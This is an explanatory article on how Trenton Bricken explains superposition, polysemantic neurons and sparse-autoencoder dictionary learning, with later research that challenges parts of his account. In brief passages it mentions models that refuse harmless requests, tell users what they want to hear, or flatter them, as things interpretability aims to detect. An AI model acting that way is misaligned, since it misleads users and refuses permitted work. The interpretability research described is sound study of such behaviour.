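# Trenton Bricken's public explanations of superposition and polysemanticity in neural networks

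## What is Bricken trying to explain, and to whom?

Trenton Bricken is a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. He is best known for his work in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the parts of a trained neural network produce its behaviour. In papers, podcasts and a doctoral thesis, he has tried to explain why a network's most obvious parts, its neurons, are hard to interpret. A single neuron is often polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Bricken traces this to superposition, in which a layer represents more properties of the input than it has neurons. Much of his research concerns the sparse autoencoder, a method for separating those properties.

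Language models are hard to understand because nobody writes their rules by hand. Engineers choose a structure, and a training process then adjusts a vast set of numbers until the network predicts text well. Bricken likes to say that such systems are "grown, not built". Someone with access to the finished network can inspect every number in it and still not know why it produced a given answer. In his Harvard thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), Bricken says he would like to look inside a model to answer questions such as why it refused a harmless request, or whether it is telling users what it actually believes or only what they want to hear.

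### Neurons, activations and features

A neuron in a neural network multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight set during training, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule to the sum, often replacing it with zero if it is negative. The result is a single number, and researchers say that the neuron fires when that number is well above zero. A layer is a group of neurons that all receive the same input, and their outputs, written in a row, form the layer's activation vector. These activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same.

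In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a very small language model whose main layer has 512 neurons. For each token of text (a word or part of one), the layer produces a list of 512 numbers. The list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with 512 axes, one for each neuron.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in Arabic or being a string of DNA. In the simplest arrangement, each feature would have its own neuron. Interpretability researchers usually make the looser assumption that a feature is a direction in the space of activations. That direction can lie along one neuron's axis, so that a single neuron represents the feature, or it can span many axes, so that the feature exists only as a pattern across many neurons.

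Two neurons are enough to see this. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) contains an example with colours. Suppose a layer of two neurons has to represent red and blue. It can put red at (1, 0) and blue at (0, 1), so that the first neuron is the red neuron, the second is the blue neuron, and a purple comes out as (1, 1). Now add green. Two axes no longer suffice for one colour each, but the three colours can still have three directions, spread evenly around a circle:

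- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−1/2, √3/2), or about (−0.5, 0.87)
- blue: (−1/2, −√3/2), or about (−0.5, −0.87)

There is no green neuron here. Green is a mixture, some negative output from the first neuron together with a larger positive output from the second. Someone who watches only the first neuron sees −0.5 for green and −0.5 for blue and cannot tell them apart. Someone who watches both can. To measure how much green is present, multiply each neuron's output by the matching entry in the green direction and add: the result is 1 when the colour is green and −0.5 when it is red or blue. (Neurons that replace negative numbers with zero could not produce these exact values, but the geometry carries over.)

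For a real layer, Bricken and colleagues write the same idea as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation vector for one input, b is a constant offset, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Most of the f's should be zero on any one input, since most properties of text are absent from most text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the directions seldom line up with the neurons because the architecture fixes the axes while training picks the directions, and the two need not match.

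Newcomers tend to stumble at this point. In *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think* (2024), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how a network could hold more features than neurons when a neuron only outputs a number, which is "so little information". The other guest, Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher then at Google, replied that if two neurons are the axes of a plane, many different things can sit at different places on it. Patel concluded that the phenomenon belonged to the space rather than to any one neuron. Bricken agreed and called it "a combinatorial code".

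### The neuron that fires for "Chinese" and fish

Bricken usually starts with what happens when a researcher takes the natural approach and studies one neuron. In the 2024 episode, he told Patel to imagine collecting the text that a given neuron fires for. The collection is baffling because it might, he said, cover ten percent of all possible inputs and include "Chinese", fish, trees and the full stops in web addresses.

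A year later, in Patel's *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025), Bricken's example was a neuron involved in Chinese, fishing, horses and perhaps a hundred other things. This time he discussed removing the neuron rather than finding what makes it fire. A researcher removes a neuron, usually by forcing its output to zero, and sees what the model then gets wrong. Bricken called the result impossible to make sense of. If a neuron has a small part in a hundred behaviours, removing it disturbs all of them a little, and none stands out as the neuron's main function.

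He named no particular model or neuron for either list, so both are best taken as illustrations. Documented cases are just as odd. Bricken and colleagues report a neuron in their 512-neuron layer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to fetch web pages). They also cite an older example from InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

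Another finding in the same paper suggests that studying neurons one at a time can miss features entirely, as well as produce messy labels. Using a sparse autoencoder, the team found a feature that fires on Hebrew script. When they looked at the texts that most strongly activated each of the layer's 512 neurons, the feature was active in none of them. A researcher who read only those texts would have had no reason to suspect that the model represented Hebrew.

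Bricken allows that some neurons can be understood without disentangling. He told Patel in 2024 that images are in some ways easier to interpret than text, a difference he attributed to the kind of data. He recalled a neuron in an image network that detected floppy ears and called it "just a neuron in the model that you could make sense of".

The remark is roughly right, but it overstates the difference between image and language models, as the cat-and-car neuron shows. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the Anthropic paper on which Bricken's account mostly rests, Elhage and colleagues note that readable and polysemantic neurons often occur in the same layer. In InceptionV1, the polysemantic share grows in the later layers. In language models, neurons in the first such layer are often extremely polysemantic. Image networks therefore also have unreadable neurons, and "impossible" is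 too strong for neurons in general. Bricken did not mention the floppy ears example when he gave listeners a short history of the field in 2025.

### What counts as a feature

If features are the right unit and neurons the wrong one, it matters what a feature is. When Patel asked him in 2024, Bricken said that a feature is a direction in activation space, and also a hidden variable that has causal influence over the system one is observing. He then weakened this definition by adding, "It's a feature if you call it a feature, it's tautological."

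The admission is accurate for half of the definition. A space of activations contains infinitely many directions, so calling something a direction rules out nothing. But the causal half can be tested. If a direction is supposed to represent marriage, a researcher can push the activations along it and see whether the model's output shifts towards marriage. Bricken used this example when Patel asked what would persuade him that features were the wrong way to think. He said that a marriage feature that did nothing to the output when strongly activated would count against his view, as would features that predicted nothing or merely sorted the data into clusters.

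Patel also worried that the word "feature" covered too much. He asked whether "bird" is the same sort of thing as love, deception, or holding a complicated proof in one's head. Bricken thought it was. He said they are all discrete units that get their meaning from their connections to other units, and he found that definition specific enough to be useful.

The weak point in this reply is the word "discrete", and Bricken raised the problem himself a moment later. His team had tried some experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, but had not looked into them very hard. He said it was plausible that a network's representations of the digits form a manifold, a continuous surface on which one can move from point to point and find some meaningful behaviour at each. Such a surface has no obvious boundary between one feature and the next. He also conceded that the number of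 features his method finds depends on how much capacity the researchers give it. With little capacity it finds a single feature for birds, and with more it finds separate features for ravens, eagles and sparrows.

In the 2023 paper, too, Bricken and his colleagues decline to say whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Similar features do appear in separately trained models, which they take as a sign that features have some existence beyond any single model. A January 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its research, still leaves open whether features are more than a useful abstraction. "Feature" is therefore best read as a working term for a direction that should make sense to a person and, when strengthened or weakened, should have the effect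 its label predicts.

### From the cerebellum to the podcast

Bricken came to this subject from biology. He graduated from Duke University in 2020 with a self-designed major in biological and artificial intelligence, then entered a Harvard doctoral programme in systems biology to apply machine learning to protein design. Within a year he had switched to computational neuroscience. The common theme of his thesis is sparsity, meaning that only a small fraction of neurons is active at any time. He studied it in both brains and machines, partly as a visiting researcher at Berkeley's Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience, where he worked with Bruno Olshausen, a pioneer of the mathematics that sparse autoencoders approximate.

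Bricken's move to Anthropic began with a chance conversation at a conference, where he met a group that included Tristan Hume. Hume's team at Anthropic was trying to make neurons easier to interpret by making their activity sparser. Bricken did a residency at Anthropic and then took a permanent job on an interpretability team that had five people when he joined. According to the contribution statement in the 2023 paper, he first implemented sparse autoencoders there and argued for them. He was still working on interpretability at the time of the 2025 podcast. According to his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he is now on Anthropic's Alignment Science team, where he is enabling Claude to audit models for misalignment automatically.

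Bricken's website lists four invited talks, which offer little explanation of polysemantic neurons. He spoke at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines in November 2021, at the Redwood Center in May 2022, in a webinar series on vector symbolic architectures (a way of computing with very long vectors) in September 2022, and in Stanford's CS25 course on transformers in March 2023. The MIT and webinar talks belong to his earlier research on sparse distributed memory, a 1980s model of how a brain might store and retrieve memories. The site gives no topic for the Redwood talk, which came before *Toy Models of Superposition*.

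The Stanford lecture is the one most likely to mislead, because Bricken uses the word "superposition" in it and had been at Anthropic for some months when he gave it in March 2023. But its subject is again the memory model and its likeness to the attention mechanism in language models. Class Central's *Stanford Seminar*, a catalogue entry for the session, describes it in the same terms and lists Bricken alongside a second doctoral student, Will Dorrell. When Bricken told the audience that a neuron can hold a superposition of patterns, he meant that several stored memories add up inside it. The claim that trained language models represent more features than they have neurons involves related arithmetic, but it is a different claim, and it is not in the title or plan he gave at the start.

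His public explanations of that claim begin with the October 2023 paper and the Twitter thread he wrote to accompany it, which reached people who already followed the field. His two episodes of the Dwarkesh Podcast were for a much broader public. The first, released on 28 March 2024, runs for more than three hours. Patel often interrupts to ask for definitions "for the audience", which is why so many of Bricken's plainest statements come from it. In the second, released on 22 May 2025, Bricken tells the story of the research from the beginning for listeners who have never heard of a feature. Speaking from memory, he says the model in the 2023 paper had two layers, but it had one.

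Bricken's thesis, dated March 2025, came between the two episodes. Its abstract needs no technical background and describes the work on language models as "pulling apart the tangled web of information" they use to think. The introduction is written at the same level, and Bricken thanks six people in the acknowledgments for reading the introduction and sending him feedback. The fourth chapter, the only one about polysemantic neurons in language models, is the text of the 2023 paper, and three of Bricken's co-authors, Chris Olah, Josh Batson and Adam Jermyn, drafted most of that text. Bricken's explanation in his own words is in the abstract, the introduction and the two long conversations with Patel.

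## Why does he say that neurons respond to unrelated things?

Bricken says a network has to represent far more features than it has room for. He argued this most fully in the 2024 episode, which Patel also titled *How to Build & Understand GPT-7's Mind*. The world has an enormous number of features, and each one appears rarely. "There's only one Dwarkesh," he told his host. A model that has to predict the whole internet doesn't have room to represent each feature separately, so training compresses them by giving them overlapping directions. Each neuron then plays a part in many features, which is why it responds to unrelated things.

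The superposition hypothesis is the idea that networks do this and that it explains polysemantic neurons. Bricken credited the result to *Toy Models of Superposition*, which he said came before he joined Anthropic. He supplied the link to language models himself, saying he thinks internet text is a good enough stand-in for a world of many rare things.

He slightly misdefined sparsity when he said that data are sparse if any given data point seldom appears. In the paper, it is the features that are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. The difference matters because an input could be unique and still contain half of all the features, and then the compression would fail.

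### Five features in two dimensions

Nobody knows the true list of features in a real network, so for *Toy Models of Superposition* Elhage and colleagues made up their own. Each input x is a list of numbers, one per feature. A number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random strength between 0 and 1. A tiny network squeezes the list into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

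h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the directions of the features, and h is the compressed version of the input. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes a reading for each feature, as in the colour example, b adds a constant to each reading, and ReLU is the rule that turns negative numbers into zero. Training reduces the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance I:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

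The simplest experiment gives the network five features of varying importance and only two dimensions to represent them. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that when every feature is always present, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network represents four, in two pairs whose members point in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged in a pentagon.

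The opposed pairs show why this helps when the two features seldom occur together. Suppose one feature pushes h to +1 along some axis and another pushes it to −1. When only the first is present, the network reads +1 for it and −1 for its opposite, and ReLU turns the −1 into a correct zero. When both are present, they cancel and the network detects neither.

Superposition requires ReLU as well as sparsity. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version of their model without ReLU, and it never represented more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the data. Bricken understandably leaves this out when he speaks, but without ReLU, having too few dimensions does not lead a model to compress its features.

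In an idealised version of the pentagon, the five features, A to E, matter equally and sit 72 degrees apart in order. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a direction with itself, 0.309 at 72 degrees and −0.809 at 144. If the lengths and the constant are set so that a lone feature at full strength has a reading of exactly 1 and its neighbours have readings of 0, then every reading is 1.447 times the total overlap, minus 0.447, with negative results set to zero.

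| Features present | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With A alone, the network makes no mistake. With the neighbours A and B, it finds both but reads them 45% too strong. A and C, which lie 144 degrees apart, are the bad case. A's reading is 1.447 × (1 − 0.809) − 0.447, or about −0.17, which becomes zero, and the same happens to C. B, which lies between them, picks up 0.309 from each and reads 0.447. The network has missed both of the features that were there and detected one that was not. Errors of this sort are called interference. (Even a lone feature reads correctly only at full strength. At half strength it comes out as 0.28.)

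How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each is active 5% of the time, two or more coincide in about 2.3% of cases, so the pentagon nearly always works. At 50%, they coincide in about 81% of cases, and the network does better to represent two features properly and leave out the rest.

A researcher studying single neurons would look at one of the two hidden numbers alone. With A placed along the first axis, the first number is 1.20 for A, 0.37 for B and E, and −0.97 for C and D. It is polysemantic because it responds positively to three unrelated features. Rotating the pentagon changes which features it responds to and can reduce them to two, but never to one.

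These hidden numbers are not quite neurons. They have no ReLU of their own, so nothing makes the axes special, and the network would work equally well with the pentagon at any angle. *Toy Models of Superposition* therefore includes a second network with a ReLU on the hidden layer, and there many neurons lined up with single features. With ten features and five neurons, the neurons shifted from monosemantic to polysemantic as sparsity rose, and some networks contained both kinds. Elhage and colleagues warn that this network leaves its hidden ReLU unused whenever possible, but superposition also appeared in a third network, which needed that ReLU to compute absolute values. They also call it "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks. The toy models show that training can produce polysemantic neurons in this way, but not that the ones in a language model arose this way.

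### Is the model short of parameters?

Bricken told Patel that a model in this regime packs in more features "than it has parameters". The paper claims that it packs in more features than it has dimensions, which is a much weaker claim. The pentagon network has ten weights and five constants, so it uses 15 parameters for five features. In general, this design uses n(m + 1) parameters for n features in m dimensions, which is always more than n.

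*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves limits on networks that must compute new features from old ones as well as store them. Its main example is a layer that takes in many yes-or-no features and computes a long list of "both this and that" combinations. For this and a broad class of similar problems, computing m′ features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ parameters, while storing m′ features can take as few as log m′ neurons. A layer of n neurons might therefore store a number of features exponential in n, but it can compute at most about n²/log n, so doubling the neurons roughly quadruples the maximum it can compute.

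Adler and Shavit conclude that a network's parameter count is a good estimate of how many features it computes, so the correct word would have been "neurons" or "dimensions" rather than "parameters". In 2025 Bricken avoided this error when he told Patel that models "just don't have enough capacity" and use each neuron for many things.

Bricken concludes that language models are "dramatically underparameterized" because they have more features to represent than dimensions. In 2025 he said that the superposition result "goes directly against" people who call neural networks overparameterized. Those people usually mean that a network has more parameters than it needs to fit its training examples exactly. Superposition involves having more features than dimensions, and a network can meet both conditions. For example, with only two training examples, the pentagon network would have 15 parameters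 to match ten numbers, but it would still have only two dimensions for five features.

He is probably still right that language models are underparameterized, but for a simpler reason. They usually train on many more tokens than they have parameters and cannot memorise them all. Image classifiers that fit their training sets perfectly are overparameterized, whether or not their neurons respond to unrelated things.

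The word came up because Patel had asked why a bigger model learns more from the same data. Bricken's answer, which he called a "very naive take", was that a small model has to operate with a lot of interference, while a bigger one can have "cleaner representations to work with". A year later, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) provided good evidence for part of this in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They gave the 2022 toy model up to 10,240 features of differing frequency and varied its width. When the network represented all its features in superposition, its error was inversely proportional to its width.

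The reason is geometric. If a space of m dimensions holds many more than m directions, some pair must overlap by at least about 1/√m, which is 0.044 in 512 dimensions and 0.022 in 2,048. Interference grows with the square of the overlap, so quadrupling the width cuts interference to about a quarter. Four families of open language models fitted the same pattern.

Representations do get cleaner with size, in the sense that features interfere with one another less, but the features in large models still overlap in superposition. These results do not answer Patel's question, because they concern how well a trained model performs rather than how much it learns from each example.

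Liu and colleagues also found that they could move the toy model into or out of superposition without changing the data, by adjusting weight decay, a routine training setting that shrinks weights. So whether "your model will learn compression," as Bricken puts it, also depends on how the model is trained.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition is a hypothesis about why researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must serve several features, so superposition implies polysemanticity. But polysemanticity does not imply superposition, because a neuron can seem to respond to unrelated things for several other reasons.

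One cause is chance. A neuron's random starting weights may favour two features, and training may then strengthen both. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, reports that Lecomte and colleagues showed mathematically that this can produce polysemantic neurons even when a network has more neurons than features, and so has room to give each feature its own neuron.

Arithmetic can also make a neuron respond to unrelated things. One natural way for a layer to multiply x by y is to compute (x + y)²/4 and subtract (x − y)²/4. A neuron that helps compute (x + y)² fires when x or y is large. It seems to represent two separate things, even though the layer has only two quantities to represent and more than enough neurons for both.

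Or the inputs may have something in common that the researcher has missed. Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher at Goodfire, now thinks this happened with InceptionV1's famous neuron for cat faces and car fronts. He argues that the neuron responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review.

In a language model, a neuron that fires for both a lender and a riverside may seem to respond to unrelated things when it is only responding to the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) tests for this by comparing the same word in different senses with different words in the same sense. In models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations consistently overlapped more for the shared word than for the shared meaning. Standard measures count that overlap as superposition. But the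 effect is confined to at most 1% of the activation dimensions, so it can explain only a small part of what Bricken describes.

None of these rules out superposition in language models. The same survey cites experiments by Gurnee and colleagues in which early layers tended to represent many features in superposition, while middle layers had dedicated neurons for some high-level features. But a neuron's response to unrelated inputs is not enough to establish superposition. Bricken was careful about this in 2024, when he said networks are hard to interpret "in a large part because of this superposition". In 2025 he described a neuron used for a hundred tasks and finished with "So that's superposition", which makes the observation sound the same as its explanation.

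### The readable neurons of 2026

In October 2026 Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay arguing that superposition had always been the wrong explanation, at least for the best-known examples. In 2019 he and Chris Olah had found the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition, in which InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature across a group of dog neurons. Cammarata now says they misread it. He argues that if the network were storing the car feature in those neurons, later neurons should recover it, but none do.

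Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. After retraining, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were readable, up from almost none. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. This is close to a direct test of Bricken's argument, which implies that smaller networks should mix more unrelated things. Cammarata reports that they did not. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for cars of every kind, and the larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars.

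For language, he studied Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. In preliminary audits, about 90% of neuron "poles" had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and he could not yet account for 2–4%. He thinks most of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that come to respond to more, related things during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might well call the neuron polysemantic.

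A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's output, and Cammarata scores the two separately. A neuron that means one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative therefore counts as two monosemantic poles, whereas Bricken would call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing, and he asks readers to treat them as a rough guide.

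In a more systematic companion paper in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some groups of its neurons for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in those groups to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and what later parts of the network do with its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that far outweighed the others. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons, and using only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that made it fire from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers concede that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

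The sparsity figure does not generalize well to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same error budget to 23 open models. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest needed 21.5%, both well above the 7.8% in the Qwen model. Although the share fell with size, the largest Gemma 3 needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, so bigger models do not give a researcher fewer neurons to follow.

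The work that bears most directly on Bricken's account comes from Anthropic's own fellowship programme, and it studies what a neuron does as well as what activates it. A neuron in a language model multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the vector that passes from layer to layer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined these contributions and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. These inputs seem as unrelated as Bricken's fish and full stops, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases.

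Outside researchers have been less impressed by the essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the understood share of leading models' inner workings below 0.01%. Hilton's estimate is compatible with the neuron counts, since knowing what each neuron responds to is far from knowing what the neurons do together. But the case does not rest on the essay alone. Earlier that year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders.

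Bricken's geometry still holds despite all this, as does much of what he says about compression. He told Patel that the vector passing between layers has "a ton of different vectors" packed into it. The scaling results concern this sort of representation, in which a model must fit more than fifty thousand tokens into at most a few thousand dimensions. The vector between layers has no neurons of its own, so readable neurons elsewhere are not evidence against superposition in it.

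The evidence is weaker for his inference that compression makes neurons unreadable. It fits the 512-neuron model that he and his colleagues studied, where the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. But most neurons in large recent models seem to have a main theme, at least when they fire strongly, so "impossible to make sense of" no longer describes them fairly. He was partly right about what happens when a researcher removes a neuron. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, so facts are indeed spread across neurons. However, the neurons involved in a fact generally represented concepts related to it.

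## How is sparse dictionary learning meant to undo superposition?

Bricken's explanation starts from the idea that training compresses many rare features into too few dimensions. Because the features were numerous and sparse before this compression, he reasons, projecting the activations into a larger space and penalising activity there should recover them. He told Patel in 2024 that the result is "very clean features", and that one can think of the procedure as "undoing the compression".

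With a 512-neuron layer, the researcher has 512 numbers and wants the strengths of several thousand features. There are more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many answers fit. In the two-neuron colour example, an output of (−0.5, 0.87) could be green at strength 1. It could also be green at strength 2 plus red and blue at strength 1 each, because equal amounts of the three colours cancel out. The only reason to prefer green alone is the assumption that few features are present at once. Dictionary learning relies on that assumption, and it must also find the features' directions, which the researcher doesn't know in advance.

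### The sparse autoencoder

The tool that Bricken and colleagues chose is a small network with two steps:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + W_d f

Here x is the activation vector, f is a much longer list of feature strengths, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from that list. The encoder, Wₑ, takes a reading for each feature. The constants in c act as thresholds, and ReLU sets any reading below its threshold to zero. Each column of the decoder, W_d, is the direction of one feature, so the second line is the sum of features and directions from the start of this account. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce a loss, averaged over billions of activation vectors:

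L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The squared error pushes the features to reconstruct the layer's activations. On its own it would do little to undo superposition, because the autoencoder could assign one feature to each neuron and copy the layer perfectly. The sum of the feature strengths, weighted by λ, penalises feature activity. In the colour example, plain green adds 1 to this sum and the three-colour mixture adds 4, so training favours green.

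The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strongly a feature is present. Suppose one feature is present at strength a and overlaps with no other active feature. The autoencoder's estimate f then minimises (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. If a is below λ/2, the autoencoder misses the feature altogether. Raising λ makes the autoencoder use fewer features to explain each activation, but it also reconstructs the activation less accurately.

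Bricken and colleagues tried several dictionary learning algorithms more powerful than a sparse autoencoder, but worried that these might extract features that the model itself cannot access. A sparse autoencoder is built much like the layer it is used to analyze, so its ability to extract features should be similar to that layer's.

They had also tried to prevent superposition, the approach Hume's team was pursuing when Bricken met him. They even trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which eliminated superposition but left the neurons polysemantic. A simple example shows why. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the word after A perfectly but otherwise splits its probability evenly among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about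 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two words, and its predictions are better overall, with a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The experiment pushed the team towards decomposing trained models instead, and it is another case of polysemantic neurons without superposition.

### Labels come afterwards

Patel asked why Bricken could not just use a linear probe, a classifier trained on activations to detect one chosen property, such as whether a statement is true. Bricken replied that with a probe "you need to know what you're looking for", and that in a space with so many dimensions it is easy to find a direction that separates the examples without representing the property. Patel objected that somebody has to label the dictionary's features too. Bricken agreed, but said the labelling happens after the autoencoder has found them.

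This matters most for properties nobody thought to look for. A probe for lying can't show what else a model has learned. With a dictionary, a researcher can at least notice when an unfamiliar feature fires for the first time, which Bricken called "a red flag".

Patel's example, Collin Burns's method, does not fit the contrast very well. It looks for a truth direction using pairs of opposite answers, without labels showing which answer is right. It is therefore also unsupervised, although the researcher still has to decide in advance to look for truth. The researcher's choices also affect what a dictionary finds. Bricken told Patel that the inputs constrain what it can find, and that a team worried about deception could deliberately include examples of models flattering their users.

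### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

For *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer model on 100 billion tokens and collected 8 billion activation vectors from its 512 neurons. They fitted dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features and mostly analyzed one with 4,096. In 2025 Bricken recalled 16,000 features, which is close to the size of another of the dictionaries (16,384), but not the largest or the one the paper mostly describes.

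Their best evidence that features are easier to interpret than neurons is a rating by Adam Jermyn, a co-author, who scored 412 samples of activity from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The samples ranged from barely active to full strength, because many neurons seem to have a single meaning when judged only by their strongest responses. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. A single rater from the team is weak evidence, but automated tests also favored features. When Claude used its own description of a feature to guess which tokens that feature would promote, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% by chance.

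The Arabic feature is an example of a good result. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. At least 27 neurons contribute noticeably to its direction, and the neuron that most resembles it responds to a mixture of languages. When the team gave the model the numbers 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value, the model produced Arabic script instead of continuing to count.

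A one-layer model is far simpler than a practical language model, so it was unclear whether the method would work at scale. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which Bricken also co-authored, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The team trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the vector that passes between layers halfway through the network. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use.

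Many of these features are much more abstract than "text in Arabic". One for the Golden Gate Bridge fires on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another fires on mistakes in computer code, including misspelt variables and division by zero, but not on misspellings in ordinary English. When the researchers set this feature to a large negative value on a faulty program, the model predicted the output the program would have given without the bug.

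### Birds, biology and anthrax

Bricken and his colleagues call it feature splitting when a larger dictionary divides a coarse feature, such as his bird feature, into finer ones. He told Patel that the finer features point in roughly the same direction as the coarse one. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

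Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a model has some ideal set of fine features, arranged in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster. If so, researchers don't need to know the correct number of features in advance. Suppose a layer has a thousand neurons and someone wants to know whether the model represents anthrax. A dictionary of two thousand features might contain only a general "biology" feature, and an anthrax feature might not appear until the dictionary has a million. To save money, Bricken suggested training the larger dictionary only on activations that point in the biology direction, rather than on everything, then repeating the process for more specific features. He compared this to a depth-first search.

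Douglas saw a risk and said it would "really suck" if the anthrax feature was under the one for coffee cans. Bricken said that would surprise him, but that someone had to check. The papers partly support him. Related features do have similar directions, but Bricken and colleagues found that features merge as well as split between dictionaries, so the structure is not quite a tree. Templeton and colleagues also found a group of earthquake features in their larger dictionaries that had no nearby counterpart in the smallest one. A search that started from the coarse features could miss such a group.

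Rare concepts are the hardest to find, and dangerous ones may well be rare. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. As a rule of thumb, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features. Bricken's search could help. If the biology feature fires on one token in a hundred, training only on those tokens makes mentions of anthrax up to a hundred times as common in the data, and a dictionary a hundredth of the size might be enough. This assumes that the required size depends on how often a concept appears in the autoencoder's own training data, which Templeton and colleagues could not establish.

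### Three features for Base64

Bricken's favourite example of splitting is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data, such as an image, as a string of letters, digits and two other symbols. The 512-feature dictionary had one feature for base64, but the 4,096-feature dictionary had three, and the team couldn't at first see why the model would need them.

Two of the three features were easy to explain, since one fired mostly on letters and the other on digits. The digit feature is useful because two digits in a row usually form a single token, so a token with one digit is unlikely to be followed by a token that starts with another. The third feature fired on some strings and not others, with no obvious rule. It responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces, and this was the clue that it fired on Base64 that decodes to readable characters (ASCII text). Bricken told Patel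 that the person who worked this out knew a great deal about Base64.

Bricken offered the story as an example of a model doing something people don't. It is also a good argument for an unsupervised method, since nobody would have trained a probe for readable Base64. But Patel concluded that if it took a colleague with obscure knowledge to understand a feature in a tiny model, a far more capable model might have features that no one could recognise. Bricken suggested falling back on the coarser feature, or having models write the labels. He knew of a feature that a person had labelled as Latin words and a model had labelled, more precisely, as Latin words that define plants. Model-written labels help when a feature involves obscure knowledge, but not when people lack the concept.

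### What would have changed his mind

Bricken said it would count against features if they predicted nothing, merely clustered the data or had no effect when forced on, or if representations formed a continuous surface. These findings are specific enough to check. Patel was still uneasy that there seemed to be no real alternative, and Bricken admitted that after years of work on superposition he was "less sympathetic to these other approaches".

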